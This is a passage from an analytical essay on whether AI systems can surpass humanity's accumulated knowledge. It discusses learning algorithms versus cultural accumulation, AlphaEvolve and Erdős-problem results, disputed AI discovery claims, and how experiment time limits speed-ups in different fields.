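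Sutton predicts that starting from human knowledge will turn out badly because researchers become attached to it, and methods that learn from experience overtake theirs. AlphaGo Zero fits this prediction, but AlphaStar became much weaker when its designers removed the human games. Sutton may have softened his view a little since, as he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about his new company Oak Lab.

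Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that imitation is not a basic learning process in animals. He argued that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without examples to follow, that squirrels learn about the world without going to school, and that school is an exception even among people. Patel replied with Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to reason out alone and so must be learned from others. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to trial and error.

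The puzzle-box experiments show that children readily copy adults, so Sutton's statement is too strong for humans. But he identifies a real difference between a child and a language model. A child who hears a word knows what sound to aim for, but has to find out by trial how to move her tongue to make it. A language model learning from text is given the exact output it should produce, so it can copy more directly but gets less practice at working out for itself how to reach a result.

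All mammals learn by trial and error, but only humans have made semiconductors. So even if trial and error is the foundation of human learning and culture is only a thin layer on top, culture may explain most of the difference between what people and squirrels achieve.

### Who built the culture?

Byrnes argues from the origins of human knowledge. People today learn most of what they know from others, but at some point nobody had farming, writing or mathematics, and no outsider supplied them. Humans invented all three without any change in brain design that could account for them. He therefore thinks the brain's learning algorithm matters most, and that an AI with a comparable algorithm could develop new fields on its own.

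Byrnes contrasts this with a thought experiment in which billions of language models are sealed in a data centre for thousands of years, with no human data or help. He is confident that they would not invent language, science and industry as people did. One reason is that a model trained on its own conclusions will sometimes train on mistakes, become more confident in them and then make worse ones.

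Byrnes's test would be an odd one for a system designed to start from human text, as some of his readers have said. A newborn left alone does badly too. The people who built civilisation could also learn from the physical consequences of their mistakes, while models in a sealed data centre have only what its designers put in it. If the models had a proof checker, they could discard invalid proofs instead of learning from them. Byrnes answers that mathematicians got started without proof checkers. That is true, but it took them thousands of years, and they could criticise each other's work.

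History shows that brains like ours can build a culture, but not that one brain can do so quickly. Humans had the same brain design for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote down a number, so something else must explain why discoveries later came so much faster. The obvious candidate is the growing stock of earlier discoveries. A good learning algorithm and accumulated knowledge could both be necessary.

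In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues more specifically that copying what people do doesn't teach a program how people keep learning on the job. When a student spends three weeks on linear algebra, her brain changes, but the text she produces records little of that change. One commenter replied that language models could keep learning without any change to the network by writing notes and reasoning over a very long text, and that reinforcement learning could make them better at it. Astra's game results support this reply for tasks that take hours, but they don't show whether notes would be enough for an AI to spend ten years becoming an expert in a field that doesn't exist yet.

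### A culture of AI copies

An AI system may not have to do all this alone. *Limits to Learning* is pessimistic about a lone superintelligence but not about groups. Developers can easily copy an AI system, and it predicts that a large population of copies will build up its own culture, which people may struggle to follow or reverse. Farrell and colleagues suggest a more benign version, in which models with different perspectives debate each other and combine their ideas.

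Henrich's equation for Tasmania can be used to explore this. Skill changes in each generation by −a + b(0.577 + ln N), where a is the typical loss in copying, b is how much learners vary and N is how many there are. Programs can copy files exactly, so suppose that a is zero. The spread b then decides how much a large population is worth. These values are invented:

| Population | Spread (b) | Gain per generation |
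|---|---|---|
| **1,000 varied agents** | 1 | 7.5 |
| **1 million varied agents** | 1 | 14.4 |
| **1 million nearly identical agents** | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Using a thousand times as many agents only about doubles the gain, and a million near-duplicates do worse than a thousand agents that try different things. Exact copying prevents the losses that Henrich described in Tasmania, but it also removes lucky errors like those that led to the kayak keel in West Greenland. The agents also have to identify the best performer, which is easy when a program can check a proof and much harder when two agents recommend different cancer drugs.

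Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether small reinforcement learning agents could accumulate knowledge across generations. The tasks included visiting a set of goals in the right order and finding a short route between many points. Each generation could watch the previous one and explore for itself. In one version, the agents learned only within a task, as a person picks up facts, while in another, each generation consisted of newly trained networks. When the training balanced watching with exploring, later generations outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime.

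That result is stronger than that of the human chains, which at best matched lone learners given equal time. One possible reason is that a new network doesn't inherit its predecessor's early habits, whereas a new person in a totem-pole chain had to relearn how to make every tool. However, the simulated tasks were simple, and the agents could see the results of their actions immediately.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had language model agents play a game in which they could give resources to each other, and each gift was worth more to the recipient than to the giver. New agents saw the strategies of the most successful members of the previous generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, but groups of GPT-4o agents did not. So whether a useful culture develops depends on the model, at least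 for models of that period. The agents were passing on a social norm, which is very different from accumulating scientific knowledge.

People can also belong to such a culture. *Machine Culture* uses Go as an example of machines leading people to explore new ideas, and players' moves did become more original after AlphaGo. Discoveries by AI systems can thus become human knowledge quite soon, so the body of knowledge that AI has to exceed keeps growing.

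### Results in mathematics, code and biology

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, resembles a culture in its design. A person provides a starting program and an automatic test for scoring programs. Language models propose changes, and the system keeps the programs that score better and builds on them. The proposals draw on human text and code, while the improvements come from a great many trials, measured by the test the person provided.

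One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method of this general kind dated from 1969 and needed 49. The saving compounds because a computer can divide a large grid into smaller ones and use the method at every level. A 1,024 × 1,024 grid has five levels, so the number of multiplications falls to (48 ÷ 49)⁵, or 90%, of what it was. Anyone can verify the method by multiplying out the algebra.

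Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The improved answers go beyond recorded human knowledge, for problems that an automatic test can score. The researchers name the need for such a test as the system's main limitation.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set removes some of this help by using 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his colleagues left behind. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, in a run with a fixed budget. Even two is a real achievement if both proofs are new and correct. The budget matters to the result because a mathematician with a promising idea might work on it for months.

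When an AI gives a solution to an open mathematical problem, it is easy to mistake a solution it found in the literature for a new one. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing them, explained that he had marked them open because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. This search was useful and may have been beyond any individual, but it produced no new mathematics.

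OpenAI made a much larger claim in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without these proofs could contain errors.

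Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the claim in the manuscript, that nobody had proved the result before and that it is worth knowing. If an expert needed two weeks per manuscript (an invented figure), checking all 722 would take one person about 28 years. By 7 October the manuscripts had been available to outside mathematicians for only a day, so it was too early to count them as 722 additions to human knowledge.

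A laboratory result from September 2026 is harder to assess. Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. But a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If so, people supplied much of the experimental knowledge, and some of it may have been unpublished.

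Even if tests confirm that the enzymes work, settling this dispute would require knowing what Claude was given and which of its suggestions the researchers hadn't already considered. Credit for a laboratory result depends on a long series of conversations, samples and measurements, whereas a mathematical proof is new or old regardless of who wrote it. Until somebody reconstructs that series, the case is weak evidence that AI can exceed what biologists collectively know.

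### When thinking becomes 100 times faster

These results come mostly from fields where trials are quick and a computer can check whether they succeeded. Checking a proof may take a minute, but an experiment on cells has to wait for them to grow, however clever the researcher is.

As a worked example with invented numbers, suppose that research proceeds in rounds, and that each round consists of 10 days of thinking followed by one experiment. AI then makes the thinking 100 times faster, so it takes 0.1 days. The speed-up is:

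(10 + experiment time) ÷ (0.1 + experiment time)

| Experiment | Time per experiment | Old time per round | New time per round | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checking a proof** | 1 minute | 10.0 days | 0.1 days | 99 |
| **Testing a large program** | 1 day | 11 days | 1.1 days | 10 |
| **Growing cells** | 10 days | 20 days | 10.1 days | 2.0 |
| **Trying a crop for a year** | 365 days | 375 days | 365.1 days | 1.03 |

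After a year, the AI in this example would be 98 years ahead of people in mathematics but only one year ahead in cell biology. Even infinitely fast thinking would barely increase the speedups in the last two rows. The maximum speedup is 1 + (thinking time ÷ experiment time), which is 2 for cell biology.

A better scientist also saves time by needing fewer experiments. Suppose that a discovery in cell biology normally takes 20 rounds, or 400 days, and that fast thinking cuts this to 202 days. If the AI also chooses its experiments well enough to need only five rounds, the discovery takes about 50 days, which is about eight times as fast as the original 400. Sample efficiency matters most here, and Byrnes's views and *Limits to Learning* would imply very different numbers.

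Running experiments in parallel also saves time if none depends on another's result. Twenty laboratories could run all 20 experiments in 10 days. But copying an AI model doesn't supply more laboratory equipment, such as incubators, and human scientists could use the 20 laboratories too.

Simulation could replace some of the experiments. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system looking for stronger materials could use a simulator for part of its reward. Building an accurate simulator requires knowledge of the material, so this works best where earlier experiments have established the rules. It is least useful for finding effects that the simulator's designers didn't know about.

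Mathematics may not keep the full 99-fold advantage, because as proofs become faster to produce, the time people spend choosing problems and understanding the answers makes up more of each round. Software has a similar difficulty. A test can show that a program does what its designer specified, but it may take months to learn whether customers want it.

### What to forecast under each hypothesis

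If the individual-learner hypothesis is right, the main thing to forecast is when somebody will find a better learning algorithm. Progress could then be sudden, and trends in today's language models would give little warning of it. The new system would need few experiments, so even laboratory sciences would move much faster. One early sign would be a program that starts without human text and becomes good at something open-ended, which Silver's company hopes to build. Another would be a steep fall in the number of trials AI systems need to learn tasks quite unlike those they were trained on.

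If the accumulated-knowledge hypothesis is right, forecasts of AI progress should treat each field separately. AI systems would quickly reach the level of good experts in fields where people have written a lot down. After that, their rate of improvement would depend on how long trials take and how well the results can be judged. Mathematics and programming would move well ahead of medicine, so a year of spectacular theorems wouldn't imply new drugs the following year. The number of automated laboratories and how freely AI systems share their results would be better guides to further progress than exam scores.

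If both a good algorithm and accumulated knowledge are necessary, AI might overtake people abruptly in some fields while others hardly change, and the gap between these fields would narrow as systems learned to choose better experiments. A forecaster could test this by recording each year how many rounds of experiment are needed in a few fields and how long each round takes. If rounds became shorter but just as many were needed, AI would mainly be speeding up human methods. A fall in the number of rounds would mean that AI was learning more from each experiment than people do.
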